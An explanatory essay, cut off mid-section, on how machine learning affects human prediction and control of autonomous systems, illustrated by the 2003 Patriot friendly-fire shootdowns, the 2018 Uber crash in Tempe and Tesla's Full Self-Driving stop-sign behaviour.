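# Machine Learning and Human Control in Autonomous Vehicles and Military Systems

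## Autonomy, learning and human control: the basic ideas

An autonomous system is a machine that pursues an assigned goal for some period without continuous human direction. Examples include driverless taxis, anti-missile batteries and drones that steer themselves onto a target. Engineers built early systems from written rules, so a person could in principle trace each action to a line of code or a number in a table. Increasingly, they instead use machine learning, in which a training program adjusts a model's internal numbers, called parameters, until its output fits recorded examples or scores well over many trials. This change affects both anticipation, which is people's ability to predict what a system will do in a given situation, and control, which is their ability to set its goal, limit its actions, intervene in time and correct it afterwards.

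Behaviour is goal-directed when it changes with circumstances to bring about a particular outcome, whether or not the system is conscious. A thermostat meets this definition because it switches the heating on when a room is cold and off when it is warm. So does a car that takes another street when roadworks close the usual one.

### What people mean by autonomy

In *Autonomous Systems* (2015), a volume published by a NATO command, Williams and Scharre define autonomy simply as a machine's ability to perform a task without human input. By this definition, a toaster and a land mine both have some autonomy. Both work through a simple mechanical switch and need no person once active, so the land mine is more dangerous only because of its task. It therefore makes little sense to call a whole machine autonomous without naming the function. A self-driving car, for example, chooses its lane and speed,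 while the passenger chooses the destination. Firlej and Taeihagh give two military examples in *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (2020). A precision-guided munition moves and detonates on its own, but people pick its target. The Samsung SGR-1 sentry gun finds targets with motion detectors but does not move or fire by itself.

Not everyone defines autonomy this way. In *A Measure for Level of Autonomy Based on Observable System Behavior*, Pittman (2024) sorts existing definitions into three views before proposing his own measure.

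- In the engineering view, autonomy is the ability to operate and make decisions without human involvement. Writers differ over whether that means no continuous involvement, no direct involvement or no human input at all.
- In the computational view, it is the ability to learn and to adapt behaviour.
- In the defence view, it is the ability to carry out a planned mission and react to uncertainties in the environment without external control.

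An engineer, and probably a defence ministry, would call a missile battery that runs on fixed rules autonomous, but under the computational view it is not, because it does not learn. If autonomy requires learning by definition, researchers cannot ask what learning adds to it.

Wheeler's *Autonomy*, a chapter in an Oxford handbook on the ethics of AI, sets out Margaret Boden's argument that a machine is more autonomous when its own past experience, and not only its designer, has shaped its responses. Two machines that were identical when built may then respond differently to the same event. It seems sensible to consider past experience when asking what makes an agent's behaviour its own, but it matters less when asking who can stop the car.

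### Autonomy and learning as separate axes

Williams and Scharre distinguish three independent dimensions: how sophisticated a machine's decisions are, its relationship to the people in charge, and the task it performs. Two axes are enough here: how much a machine does without human input (its independence), and whether engineers wrote its behaviour or a training process produced it.

| | Behaviour written as rules | Behaviour learned from data or trials |
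|---|---|---|
| Little independence | Thermostat | Photo classifier |
| Much independence | Fixed-rule missile defence battery | Learned driver |

The thermostat fits its box imperfectly because it runs unsupervised while the house is empty, but it belongs in the upper row because it controls only one switch. The photo classifier, a network that labels pictures, may contain millions of learned parameters, but it takes no action itself; a person reads the label and decides what to do with it. The missile battery compares a radar track with written criteria and can fire based on the result. The learned driver steers and brakes in traffic using responses acquired through training.

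A machine's capacity to learn and its autonomy can change independently. The Nest thermostat learns a household's habits and adjusts the temperature to suit them, but it controls the same heating as the mechanical thermostat it replaces. An engineer who connected the photo classifier to the trigger of a gun would create a weapon with considerable autonomy without changing the network.

*Toward a Science of Autonomy for Physical Systems* (Hager, Rus and colleagues, 2015) draws the line differently. It defines automation as a process that follows rules fixed in advance for every anticipated input, which engineers can test against all those inputs or a representative set. Autonomy begins where nobody can write a rule for every situation, as with a car that must reach an address through whatever traffic it meets. This definition combines the two axes, but it explains why they tend to rise together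 in practice. A programmer can list the states of a boiler but not those of a city street, and learning from examples is the obvious way around that problem.

### From sensing to action

A driving system repeats the same cycle many times a second. In the sensing stage, it uses camera, radar or laser signals to estimate what objects are around it and where they are. It then predicts how those objects will move over the next few seconds, plans a path and a speed, and sends commands to the steering, motor and brakes. Military writers describe a similar cycle as observe, orient, decide and act. Firlej and Taeihagh point out that a machine can be more independent at some stages than at others.

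The use of learning can also vary from stage to stage. Suppose a car comes up behind a cyclist. In one design, a neural network processes the image and reports a cyclist 31 metres ahead moving at four metres a second. A formula projects that motion in a straight line, a written rule requires 1.5 metres of clearance, and a controller turns the wheel. Only the sensing is learned, and it is the natural place to start because nobody has managed to define a cyclist's appearance in terms of pixels. The engineers might next replace the straight-line formula with a network trained on the recorded paths of real cyclists, and then replace the rule-based planner with a learned one. The International Transport Forum's *AI, Machine Learning and Regulation* (2025) lists AI models used to locate the vehicle, understand the scene, plan the path, control the vehicle and interact with its user.

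End-to-end systems take this development furthest, using learned components to turn sensor data into actions with few or no hand-written decision rules in between. A car with such a system may still leave the cyclist 1.5 metres of space, but that figure is no longer written anywhere in the software where an engineer could look it up or change it.

### Copying and trial and error

A system's policy is the rule that maps its observations to actions. In a learned system, the policy is usually a neural network, and two families of methods produce most learned policies.

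Imitation learning trains a policy to copy recorded human behaviour. The data are pairs: what the sensors registered at a given moment, and what the human driver did. Training adjusts the parameters to shrink the average gap between the two, for instance

average over all recorded moments of (policy's action − human's action)².

The goal is implicit in the examples of human driving, which also contain the drivers' bad habits. A known weakness of the method is that a small error takes the car slightly off the paths that people drove, where there are fewer examples, so the next error is likely to be larger.

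Reinforcement learning trains a policy by trial and error, mostly in simulation. A reward function scores what happens, and training raises the expected total

r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

where each r is the reward at one step and γ, a number slightly below 1, makes later rewards count for less. Here designers do write the goal down, as a formula, and leave the means to the training process. The formula may commit them to more than they had in mind. If every metre of progress earns 1 point and a collision costs 1,000, then, discounting aside, a collision that gains the car more than a kilometre is worth having.

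Policies of both sorts depend on the situations that occurred in training. Distribution shift is a difference between those situations and the ones a system meets in use. Wheeler repeats a story, which may not be true, about a network meant to tell enemy tanks from friendly ones. Most photographs of enemy tanks had cloudy skies and most photographs of friendly tanks had clear skies, so the network learned to classify the skies instead. He also describes a better attested experiment in which researchers altered photographs of cars by amounts invisible to the human eye, and a network that had classified the cars correctly rejected the altered photographs. He worries that trained networks may sort the world into categories that people do not share.

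Systems that follow written rules have this problem too. Williams and Scharre called machine intelligence "brittle" in 2015 because machines of the day failed, often badly, when events pushed them outside their programmed parameters. However, people can at least read the parameters of a written rule.

### Frozen models and online learning

In road vehicles, engineers normally train a model, test it, fix its parameters and then install it. This is called a frozen model, and it uses the same parameters until somebody installs a new version. In online learning, the system keeps adjusting its parameters after deployment. Many people assume that all learning machines do this, and the computational definition of autonomy somewhat encourages that assumption.

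The clearest evidence comes from a United Nations working party on vehicle rules. In May 2023 it discussed *Industry Position on usage of AI Machine Learning* (2023), a paper from CLEPA and OICA, the trade bodies of the parts suppliers and the carmakers. An expert from the International Telecommunication Union praised the paper's sequence of development, testing, freezing and deployment, and advised the working party to consider a general ban on online learning in automotive products. The French expert welcomed the principle that software should be validated and then frozen. The paper is a piece of lobbying, and its main message was that existing rules still worked. But the industry and the regulators share an interest in frozen software, because a car that rewrote its own software would soon cease to be the car that an authority had approved. In another session, recorded by GlobalAutoRegs,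 a site that collects the UN papers, the carmakers' expert accepted that a new version of AI software that affects a vehicle's approval itself needs approval before deployment. This evidence does not cover weapons, where the practice has to be established case by case.

The misunderstanding has a basis in how fleets are updated. Cars send recordings back to the manufacturer, whose engineers select some of them, retrain the model, test it and release an update that changes how thousands of vehicles behave. GlobalAutoRegs records that the UN discussions distinguish this process from continuous learning in an individual vehicle. The difference matters for control because a fleet update has a date and a version number, and people decide whether to release it and can usually return to the previous version. If each car instead adjusted itself to the streets it drove on, people would have none of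 these means of control, and no two cars would be quite alike.

Freezing a model does not make it easy to predict. Williams and Scharre describe autonomous systems as not always giving the same output for the same input. A frozen network normally does, unless its designers have added randomness. But a camera on a moving car never delivers the same image twice, so drivers and engineers can seldom rely on this repeatability outside the laboratory.

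### Driving levels and places in the loop

For cars, the standard vocabulary comes from SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), which defines six levels. At level 0, no feature steers or controls speed on a sustained basis. A level 1 feature does one of the two, and a level 2 feature does both while the driver supervises. At level 3, the system drives but the person must take over on request. At level 4, the system drives within a limited area or set of conditions and nobody needs to take over. Level 5 has no such limits. NHTSA's *Levels of Automation*, a one-page summary from the US road-safety regulator, describes the levels by what the occupant does, with "you drive, you monitor" at the lower levels and "you ride" at the top two. A level applies to the feature in use and describes the role its design gives the person, whatever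 the person actually does, so someone who stops watching the road with adaptive cruise control engaged is still the driver. The levels don't indicate whether a feature uses machine learning, and a level 2 feature may consist of written rules or of one large neural network.

People discussing military systems more often classify them by the person's place in the loop of sensing and acting. With a human in the loop, the machine stops and waits for a person before it continues. With a human on the loop, it proceeds by itself while a person watches and can stop it. With a human out of the loop, nobody can intervene. In 2015, Williams and Scharre counted at least 30 nations that had or were developing defensive on-the-loop weapons for attacks too fast for people to answer unaided.

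A person can have a role in a system's decisions without having much control over them. Firlej and Taeihagh quote a US delegation's remark, made at international talks on autonomous weapons, that an operator who is "only reflexively pressing a button" to approve a machine's recommendations exercises little judgement. A supervisor with a stop button and three seconds to understand a radar screen can hardly exercise more. Firlej and Taeihagh distinguish direct control, such as the power to override a decision, from indirect control, which depends on how far people can trust the system's performance. The less time there is for direct control, the more depends on what designers and testers could foresee, which is partly what diplomats are arguing about when they debate "meaningful human control".

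### A rule and a network side by side

One car's software contains the instruction "stop if an object is within 20 metres". Another car's braking is controlled by a network trained on a million recorded stops and the ordinary driving between them. What can an engineer find out about each car before either has moved?

An engineer can predict many of the rule's effects with pencil and paper. Braking distance is speed squared divided by twice the deceleration. With hard braking of 7 metres per second squared, a car at 60 km/h needs just under 20 metres to stop, so the rule barely suffices even if the brakes act instantly. At 80 km/h the car needs about 35 metres and would hit a stationary obstacle at more than 50 km/h. The engineer can also see that the car will stop for a drifting plastic bag and will never get through a traffic jam. Anyone can establish in ten minutes, without testing the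 car, that the rule is bad. However, the rule doesn't define what counts as an object. If a learned detector decides that, some of the uncertainty about the network also applies to the rule.

The network will very likely drive better. Its training data contain people braking earlier at higher speeds and ignoring plastic bags, and it can learn both habits even if nobody thought of them. The engineer can print out all its parameters, but she can't read them as statements about distance or bags. She can examine the training data and test results. If the recordings come from dry summer roads, she has reason to worry about snow, but they don't tell her what the car will do in it. If most of the million stops took place behind another car, the network may have learned to respond to brake lights and might not stop for a fallen tree.

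Testing narrows the uncertainty by a calculable amount. If the network brakes correctly in all of 10,000 test scenes, engineers can be 95 per cent confident that its true failure rate is below about 3 in 10,000. At that rate, a car that meets fifty such scenes a day could miss one roughly every two months. The calculation holds only if the test scenes are representative of those the car will meet on the road. The International Transport Forum notes that scenario tests can give assurance for common situations but are harder to construct for rare ones, because data on them are scarce. It also notes that manufacturers may tune a system to the known tests. Engineers can therefore estimate how often the network will fail on familiar roads, but they mostly cannot predict which scenes it will fail in.

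Williams and Scharre cite two British defence ministry definitions with a similar contrast. Anyone who knows an automated system's rules can predict its output, while an autonomous aircraft may be predictable in its overall activity but not in its individual actions.

The two cars also differ in how engineers correct them. To make the first car brake sooner, an engineer changes 20 to 40 and can work out the consequences, including any new problems. To change the second, engineers collect more examples, retrain it and repeat the tests, because retraining can also change behaviour they wanted to keep.

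### Four questions for every case

The comparison suggests what to ask of a real car or weapon, whether or not it learned its behaviour.

1. Where did people specify the goal? It may lie in written rules, in recorded human behaviour, in a reward function or in an operator's order, and often in several of these at once.
2. What could people foresee? The answer depends on who is asking, since a designer with the test results can foresee more than a driver or a soldier can.
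3. Who could intervene, and with how much time? A person needs a working means of stopping the machine, and also enough seconds to notice that something is wrong and to understand it.
4. How did people correct the behaviour afterwards? They may have changed a rule, retrained a model, restricted where the machine operates or changed the instructions to its operators, and the correction may or may not have worked.

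## Before learned decisions: the Patriot shootdowns of 2003 and the Tempe crash of 2018

In 2003, American Patriot missile batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, one over Kuwait and one over Iraq. In 2018, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. Programmers had written the Patriot's firing criteria. The car probably relied on machine learning to recognise objects, but engineers had written the most important rules for how it responded to them. The two cases give some idea of how much control people can lose to automation even when a machine's decisions are not learned.

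### Patriot's two firing modes

The US Army has used Patriot since the early 1980s, at first against aircraft and since 1991 mainly against ballistic missiles. A battery has a radar, a control station and several launchers. Its computer sorts each object on the radar into a category, such as aircraft, ballistic missile or anti-radiation missile. An anti-radiation missile homes in on a radar's emissions, so a battery that detects one is probably its target. Programmers set the criteria for each category, including the object's flight profile and whether it answers an electronic identification signal.

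Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, had worked with Patriot for more than 35 years when he wrote *Patriot Wars* (2017), which describes the system's two modes. In semi-automatic mode, the system does not fire until an operator authorises it. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it. Switching to automatic moves the operator from in the loop to on the loop.

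One of the contractor's engineers told Hawley that the automatic mode's firing logic came from Safeguard, a system that the United States briefly deployed in the 1970s to intercept nuclear warheads at the edge of space. In a nuclear war, occasionally hitting the wrong target would have mattered little. Patriot covers lower and much more crowded airspace. Hawley's early studies suggested that automatic mode was unsuitable against aircraft, and the Army's first guidance told crews not to use it. That changed in the 1991 Gulf War because engagements with ballistic missiles were too fast and complicated for people to handle themselves. Crews reported some near misses with friendly aircraft, but the Army left the war with great confidence in automatic mode.

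### The Tornado

Shortly before 3 a.m. local time on 23 March 2003, an RAF Tornado was descending towards an air base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. A Patriot crew was watching for ballistic missiles when a symbol on their display indicated an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. They sent the identification signal, got no reply and fired, killing both airmen in the Tornado. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the findings of the RAF board of inquiry.

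The software had applied its rules correctly. The Tornado's flight profile met the criteria for an anti-radiation missile when it began its descent. Programmers had made those criteria very broad to cover the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide, and the board thought they should have fitted the known Iraqi threat much more closely. Broad criteria could catch an unfamiliar missile that narrow ones might miss, but they also increased the chance that a friendly aircraft would match.

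The battery would not have fired if the Tornado had replied to its encrypted identification signal. The Tornado's equipment had passed a check before the engines started, but the board concluded that it had a fault, most likely a power failure that triggered no warning in the cockpit. The airmen knew the procedure for flying without identification but had no reason to follow it. All coalition aircraft also used an unencrypted code, but the battery could not check it because nobody had loaded the codes. The battery's communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so the crew could reach headquarters only through a radio relay with a neighbouring battery. They also lacked the wider picture of air traffic that might have helped them recognise the Tornado as friendly.

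The crew had about one minute to decide. The Army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and their training had covered generic threats more than false alarms. The board believed that if the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. US Central Command's investigators concluded that the crew had followed their procedures and rules of engagement, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

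A person approved this launch and had more time to consider it than is usual in missile defence. The approval added little protection because the crew had almost no information independent of the computer's classification. The one independent check was the identification signal, and the lack of a reply seemed to confirm the computer's mistaken classification.

### The F/A-18

After a Patriot battery shot down the Tornado, commanders wanted an additional check before any further launch. They left the system in automatic mode but ordered the batteries to put their launchers on standby, so that no launcher could fire until someone returned it to ready.

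On 2 April, according to Hawley, radar interference produced a false ballistic missile track. The tactical director, who was in charge at the battalion's control post, ordered: "Bring your launchers to ready." The director meant the batteries to prepare for a possible launch, but they were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. The missile used its own seeker for the last part of its flight. With no ballistic missile to find, it hit a US Navy F/A-18 that happened to be in the area, killing the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

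Other accounts differ from Hawley's. The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the Pentagon, says the system classified the aircraft as a ballistic missile, while in Hawley's version it classified interference as one and the Patriot missile found the aircraft later. The military inquiry also placed more blame on the soldiers. Ricks (2004), in *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet*, reported that the inquiry traced the shootdown to operators at two batteries. NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* adds that soldiers had violated standard launch procedures, though the published summary did not explain how. An Army board recommended a reprimand for the tactical director for failing to terminate the engagement after launch, which Hawley considers hindsight. The public record doesn't settle how far the operators were at fault, but of these accounts only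 Hawley's explains how an order to prepare became an order to fire.

The rules were simple. The system had two firing modes and the launchers had two states, and only one of the four combinations, automatic mode with the launchers ready, allowed the system to fire by itself. The tactical director either did not know which mode the batteries were in or forgot it under pressure. Commanders had added the standby procedure as a safeguard, but it meant that a routine order to prepare could now start an attack.

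### Few missiles among many aircraft

Patriot performed well against its intended targets. The Defense Science Board found that Patriot crews engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended, with eight successes and one probable success. But coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the same 30 days, within reach of some 60 Patriot units. The board calculated that the units could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times, so even very rare errors could lead to a shootdown.

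If the software mistook a friendly aircraft for a missile on only one sortie in 10,000, it would produce about four false alarms over 41,000 sorties. With nine real missiles, nearly a third of all alarms would be false, even though the software had classified 99.99 per cent of friendly flights correctly. If the enemy had fired 900 missiles instead, the same four false alarms would make up less than half a per cent of all alarms. An operator who trusted every alarm would therefore do badly in the first case and fairly well in the second, using the same software.

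In fact, two of the eleven engagements by US units were wrong, or 18 per cent. The Defense Science Board thought a largely automatic system, with operators who trusted it, would have suited heavy missile attacks but was a poor match for conditions in Iraq. It was also puzzled that nobody had properly fixed the encrypted identification system, which had performed poorly in many training exercises.

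### Six seconds in Tempe

The car was a Volvo XC90 that Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had fitted with its own driving system. On the night of 18 March 2018, it was travelling at about 44 mph along a street in Tempe with an operator in the driver's seat. A 49-year-old woman was pushing a bicycle across the street, away from any crosswalk. *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), by the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, describes in detail what the software did.

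To predict where an object would go, the software first gave it a label, such as vehicle, bicycle, pedestrian or "other". Most labels came with a typical goal, such as continuing along the lane for a vehicle in a traffic lane. The software combined this goal with the object's previous positions, known as its tracking history. But whenever the label changed, the software discarded that history. It assumed that objects labelled "other" would stay where they were.

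| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path | Other events |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None | Radar first detects her, about 350 feet ahead |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary | Lidar, a laser sensor, detects her as a new object |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary | Label changes, so there is no history |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane | |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and along the next lane | Each switch erases the history |
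| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary | Label changes again |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane | |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane | Software plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Steering around her is no longer possible; braking delay begins |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Delay ends; alarm sounds |
| 0.02 | | | Operator turns the wheel; speed 39 mph |

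The delay at 1.2 seconds was deliberate. Uber's engineers worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently for no reason, so they programmed it to wait for one second whenever avoiding a collision required very hard braking. During that second, the software checked the hazard and looked for another path. The operator was supposed to take over, but the software did not alert her. If a collision was still avoidable afterwards, the car would brake as hard as its limits allowed. If not, it would sound an alarm and slow down gently, because it had not been designed to brake hard just to make a collision less severe.

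The braking rules also limited deceleration to 7 metres per second squared and its rate of increase to 5 metres per second cubed, so the car needed 1.4 seconds to reach the maximum deceleration. The recorded speeds imply that the car was about 22 metres from the woman when the delay began. If it had started braking immediately within these limits, it would still have hit her at roughly 30 to 35 mph. With the faster build-up that Uber later adopted (20 metres per second cubed), it would have hit her at a little over 20 mph.

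The Volvo also had a factory-fitted emergency braking system that could detect pedestrians, but Uber had set it to switch off whenever Uber's own system was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes could not prioritize one of two conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations in the woman's movement. Its system would have avoided her in 17 of them and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, so it probably overstates how well the system would have performed, but an independent British test on a closed course also found that the car either missed a dummy or slowed considerably before hitting it.

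### Sorting perception faults from written rules

The NTSB mentions machine learning but does not identify which parts of the car's software used it. Developers normally train object classifiers on examples, so the changing labels probably came from a learned component. The braking delay, the limits on braking, the rule that discarded an object's history and the decision to switch off Volvo's system were human design choices.

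The reason for the wrong labels is less clear. In one passage, the NTSB attributes them to a design that made no allowance for jaywalking pedestrians. Elsewhere, it says the software could identify such pedestrians but did not assign them the goal of crossing the road. There it attributes the wrong labels to the general difficulty of recognising objects. The second explanation fits better with the agency's technical description, in which the software could predict a jaywalker's path from her observed speed as long as it kept labelling her as a pedestrian. If that is right, the perception component failed to recognise her, and a written rule then made this failure much more dangerous.

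The sensors had detected an object in the road 5.6 seconds before impact and tracked it until the crash. Software that kept the object's earlier positions could have calculated that it was crossing, whatever its label. Uber changed its software to do this after the crash. This is some evidence against blaming the classifier alone, because engineers know that classifiers make mistakes and can write the surrounding rules to reduce the effects of those mistakes.

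### Why supervisors fail

The last safeguard was the operator, who looked down about six seconds before impact and looked up again one second before it. Her phone was streaming a television show. In the 31.5 minutes the car had been moving on public roads, she had looked towards the bottom of the centre console 34 per cent of the time, once for 26.5 seconds. The NTSB calculated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice the woman and begin to respond. It named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause of the crash and Uber's poor safety practices as contributing factors.

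In 1983, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge had already described in "Ironies of Automation" how designers automate a task partly because they consider people unreliable, then leave people to do whatever the designers could not automate, which usually includes taking over when something goes wrong. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, found the same pattern in the missile system. (MANPRINT is the Army's programme for fitting equipment to its users.) Patriot's developers paid little attention to which tasks the automation left to the operators, or to whether the operators could reasonably perform them.

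People fail at these leftover tasks in at least two ways. Automation bias is relying on a machine's output without good reason, as when a crew accepts a classification it should question. Automation complacency is inadequate monitoring of a machine that usually works. The Patriot crews are the clearer example of bias, and Uber's operator is the clearer example of complacency, though a general at the Army's air defence school saw both in his crews. He described their job to Hawley's laboratory as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic".

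Studies of complacency that the NTSB reviewed, in settings from air traffic control to simulated industrial plants, found that people are worse at noticing failures when failures are rare. As a system improves, its supervisor therefore becomes less likely to catch the errors that remain. Uber's operator had completed the same route 73 times in autonomous mode. People who supervise learned driving systems have the same problem.

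Alarms help only when the software detects a problem in time; otherwise, the supervisor has to notice it unaided. About 19 minutes before the crash, the car warned the operator that its driving system was disengaging, and she took control within three seconds. The system could warn her because it had detected its own disengagement. It did not identify the pedestrian as a danger until 1.2 seconds before impact, so even an immediate alarm would have come too late for a three-second response.

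Uber had also made her task harder. In autumn 2017, it cut the crew of each test car from two people to one, which allowed it to run more cars. The remaining operator had to watch the road and record events on a tablet. The cars had cameras facing the driver, but managers seldom looked at the recordings unless somebody had reported a violation. They still caught 18 operators breaking the company's phone policy in the eleven months to February 2018, which should have warned them that the safeguard was unreliable.

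Experts disagree about how far better training and design could improve human supervision. The Defense Science Board recommended giving Patriot operators more oversight and control. Hawley supported similar changes, but in 2017 he called reliable supervision of a complex automated system "an unreasonable performance expectation" in many respects. He had also seen officials satisfy a requirement for "positive human control" with little more than somebody sitting at the console. More control could help, because an operator who makes real decisions throughout an engagement has more reason to stay alert than one who waits for a rare mistake, but ballistic missiles often leave no time for those decisions.

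### How predictable the written rules were

The first section's comparison between a braking rule and a network suggested that people can predict a rule's effects by reading it. These accidents support the weaker claim that people can easily understand each rule on its own. Most of the rules had a sensible purpose, but they caused trouble in combination with other conditions. Discarding the history of a relabelled object does little harm if labels are stable, but it is dangerous when a classifier keeps relabelling a person with a bicycle. Broad missile criteria are safer if friendly aircraft can always identify themselves.

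Reading the Patriot software would have revealed only part of the danger to the Tornado. To foresee the shootdown, someone would have needed to know the firing criteria, the approach route to the air base, the weaknesses of the aircraft's identification equipment and the missing codes at one battery. Different organisations held these facts. The RAF board noted, for example, that the people who wrote the return procedures had not accounted for the positions of the Patriot batteries.

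Still, both accidents were foreseeable. Operational tests had shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified objects, but Hawley found that developers never fully fixed the problem in software upgrades and that information about it did not reach operator training. He had written a paper in 1992 on the risks of automated air defence, and a member of the Army's investigating team later told him that it had predicted everything that happened to Patriot in Iraq. Uber's cars had driven the route of the Tempe crash about 50,000 times. The company used motorised dummies to train its operators to watch for jaywalkers, but its software could not assign a pedestrian the goal of jaywalking.

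So somebody could usually have predicted the failure, but the people who needed the prediction either did not receive it or did not act on it. Written rules at least make such predictions possible. An engineer who had examined the Uber software could have told a colleague exactly when it would discard an object's past positions. With a learned policy, it may be impossible to give such a specific warning.

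### Correcting the systems

Written rules also made the Tempe software fairly easy to correct. Uber's engineers kept the tracking history when labels changed, added crossing the road as a possible goal for pedestrians, removed the braking delay and allowed hard braking to reduce the severity of a crash. They moved their radars to another frequency so that Volvo's emergency braking could stay on. In the company's simulation of the crash, a September 2018 version of the software recognised the woman 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time. Uber ran this test itself on a situation its engineers already knew, so it is weak evidence of how the software would handle other situations. The company also put a second person back in each car and limited testing to a one-mile loop at 25 mph or less.

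The standby order, the first correction to Patriot, did not prevent a battery from shooting down the F/A-18 ten days later. The Air Force then barred the batteries from firing without its permission, even in self-defence. Hawley notes that getting permission often took too long to stop ballistic missiles, which effectively ended Patriot's role in the war. The Army later added more oversight of firing decisions and taught trainees to question the system's classifications, but it did not lengthen the training by much. Recent losses do not clearly show whether these changes worked. Toropin (2026), in *U.S. military explains cause of F16 crash over the Middle East*, writes that Kuwaiti air defences shot down three American F-15Es in March 2026, but New Lines Magazine's *A Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* cites conflicting reports over whether a Patriot missile or a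 Kuwaiti fighter was responsible.

### Answers to the four questions

People specified the Patriot's goal through firing criteria and rules of engagement, and the car's through a mapped route and written driving rules. Designers and testers could have foreseen most of the failures, but the Patriot crews and the Tornado's airmen had much less information. The crew that shot down the Tornado had about a minute to intervene. The tactical director could have aborted the missile that hit the F/A-18 after its launch, but only after realising that the order had caused a launch. Uber's operator would have had two to four seconds to intervene if she had been watching the road. Afterwards, Uber changed specific rules and restricted where it tested, while the military restricted who could authorise a launch and later revised its training. Uber's changes worked in a simulation of the same crash, but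 the military's first change contributed to a second shootdown.

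## Driving learned from human drivers: Tesla's Full Self-Driving

Tesla's Full Self-Driving, or FSD, steers, accelerates and brakes on city streets and highways while a person supervises. Despite its name, it is a level 2 system, so the driver remains responsible. Tesla first released it to a small group of customers in 2020. Over the next four years, the company replaced hand-written driving rules with a neural network trained on recordings of human drivers. For example, Tesla first wrote rules for handling stop signs and later left them to the network.

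### A rolling stop written in code

Many drivers slow down at a stop sign, see nobody coming and carry on without stopping. In October 2020, Tesla programmed FSD to do the same. Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2022), a filing with the US road-safety regulator NHTSA, lists seven conditions for this "rolling stop". The driver had to enable the function in the settings. The car had to be approaching an all-way stop at less than 5.6 mph, and every road entering the intersection had to have a speed limit of 30 mph or less. Visibility had to be sufficient, and the software had to detect no relevant moving cars and no relevant pedestrians or cyclists nearby. If any condition failed, the car came to a complete stop.

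Tesla met NHTSA twice in January 2022 to discuss the function and decided to disable it the day after the second meeting. The recall covered 53,822 cars, and an over-the-air update switched the function off. Tesla knew of no collisions caused by the function. Tesla and NHTSA could discuss exact speeds and conditions because someone had written them down, and Tesla could remove the behaviour without retraining the system.

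A year later, Fortune (2023) reported that Tesla was recalling all 362,758 vehicles with FSD. Among other faults, the software could drive straight on from a turn-only lane, and it could still fail to stop completely. Tesla had not yet moved to its end-to-end network, so these unintended faults came from hand-written driving code, as the earlier deliberate one had.

### What Tesla removed

In August 2023, Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, livestreamed a drive in a car running version 12 of FSD. *Key Takeaways From Tesla CEO Elon Musk's FSD V12 Test Drive* (Kothari, 2023) reports that Musk said version 11 had over 300,000 lines of C++ code and version 12 had "basically none of that". Version 12 had no code instructing the car to slow down for speed bumps, leave room for cyclists or halt at a stop sign. It had learned to do these things from videos of people driving.

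Tesla was more specific in its release notes for customers, quoted in Electrek's *Tesla finally releases FSD v12, its last hope for self-driving*, where it said that a single end-to-end network had replaced the code for driving on city streets. The change reached highway driving only at the end of September 2024, according to Fortune (2025). These statements are about the code that chooses how to drive. FSD still has other parts that people designed, such as the sequence of warnings for an inattentive driver, which ends with the car slowing to a halt.

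During the livestream the car slowed at one stop sign, rolled over the painted line and continued. Ashok Elluswamy, who led the software team, cited data Tesla had analysed and said that only 0.5 per cent of people stop at stop signs. He gave no sample size or definition of stopping, so the figure is best treated as rough. Musk added that Tesla had specially trained the system to obey stop signs because regulators insisted on it.

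A simplified calculation shows why special training was necessary. Suppose 199 of every 200 recorded drivers cross the line at 4 mph and one stops. A network trained to minimise its average squared error will learn to cross at the average speed, 3.98 mph, and its training error will be low. To bring that average below 0.1 mph, engineers would have to raise the share of full stops in the data from 0.5 per cent to more than 97.5 per cent. A network that chose the most common behaviour instead of the average would also roll through. Tesla's actual training is more complicated, but it faces the same difficulty because most recorded drivers don't make the full stop that the law requires.

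The rolling stop of 2020 and the one in the livestream looked much alike to a bystander. Tesla had chosen the first and could switch it off, but it had to retrain the network to remove the second. It then had to check that the extra examples of full stops had not taught the car to stop where it shouldn't, such as at a sign meant for a side road.

### Training a driver by imitation

Tesla's *Article 39*, a filing that seeks approval for FSD in Europe, describes a network that learns to "imitate high quality and safe driving from humans". It gives few details of the training. The simplest form of imitation learning, which researchers call behaviour cloning, works as follows.

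1. People drive while the car records them. Tesla's cars have eight cameras, which according to Musk deliver 36 frames per second.
2. Engineers select the recordings worth copying. Musk said that large amounts of mediocre data do not improve the driving, so this choice does much of the work that written rules used to do.
3. Over millions of clips, a training program adjusts the network until its action, or its path for the next few seconds, comes close to the human's.
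4. Engineers test the network on recordings that they kept out of the training.
5. The network drives.

In the recordings used for training and testing, a human drove the car, so if the network gives a wrong answer for frame 200, frame 201 still shows the road as the human driver saw it. In the last step, the network drives the car on a real road, and a wrong answer for frame 200 affects what the camera records in frame 201.

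### Small errors on a long journey

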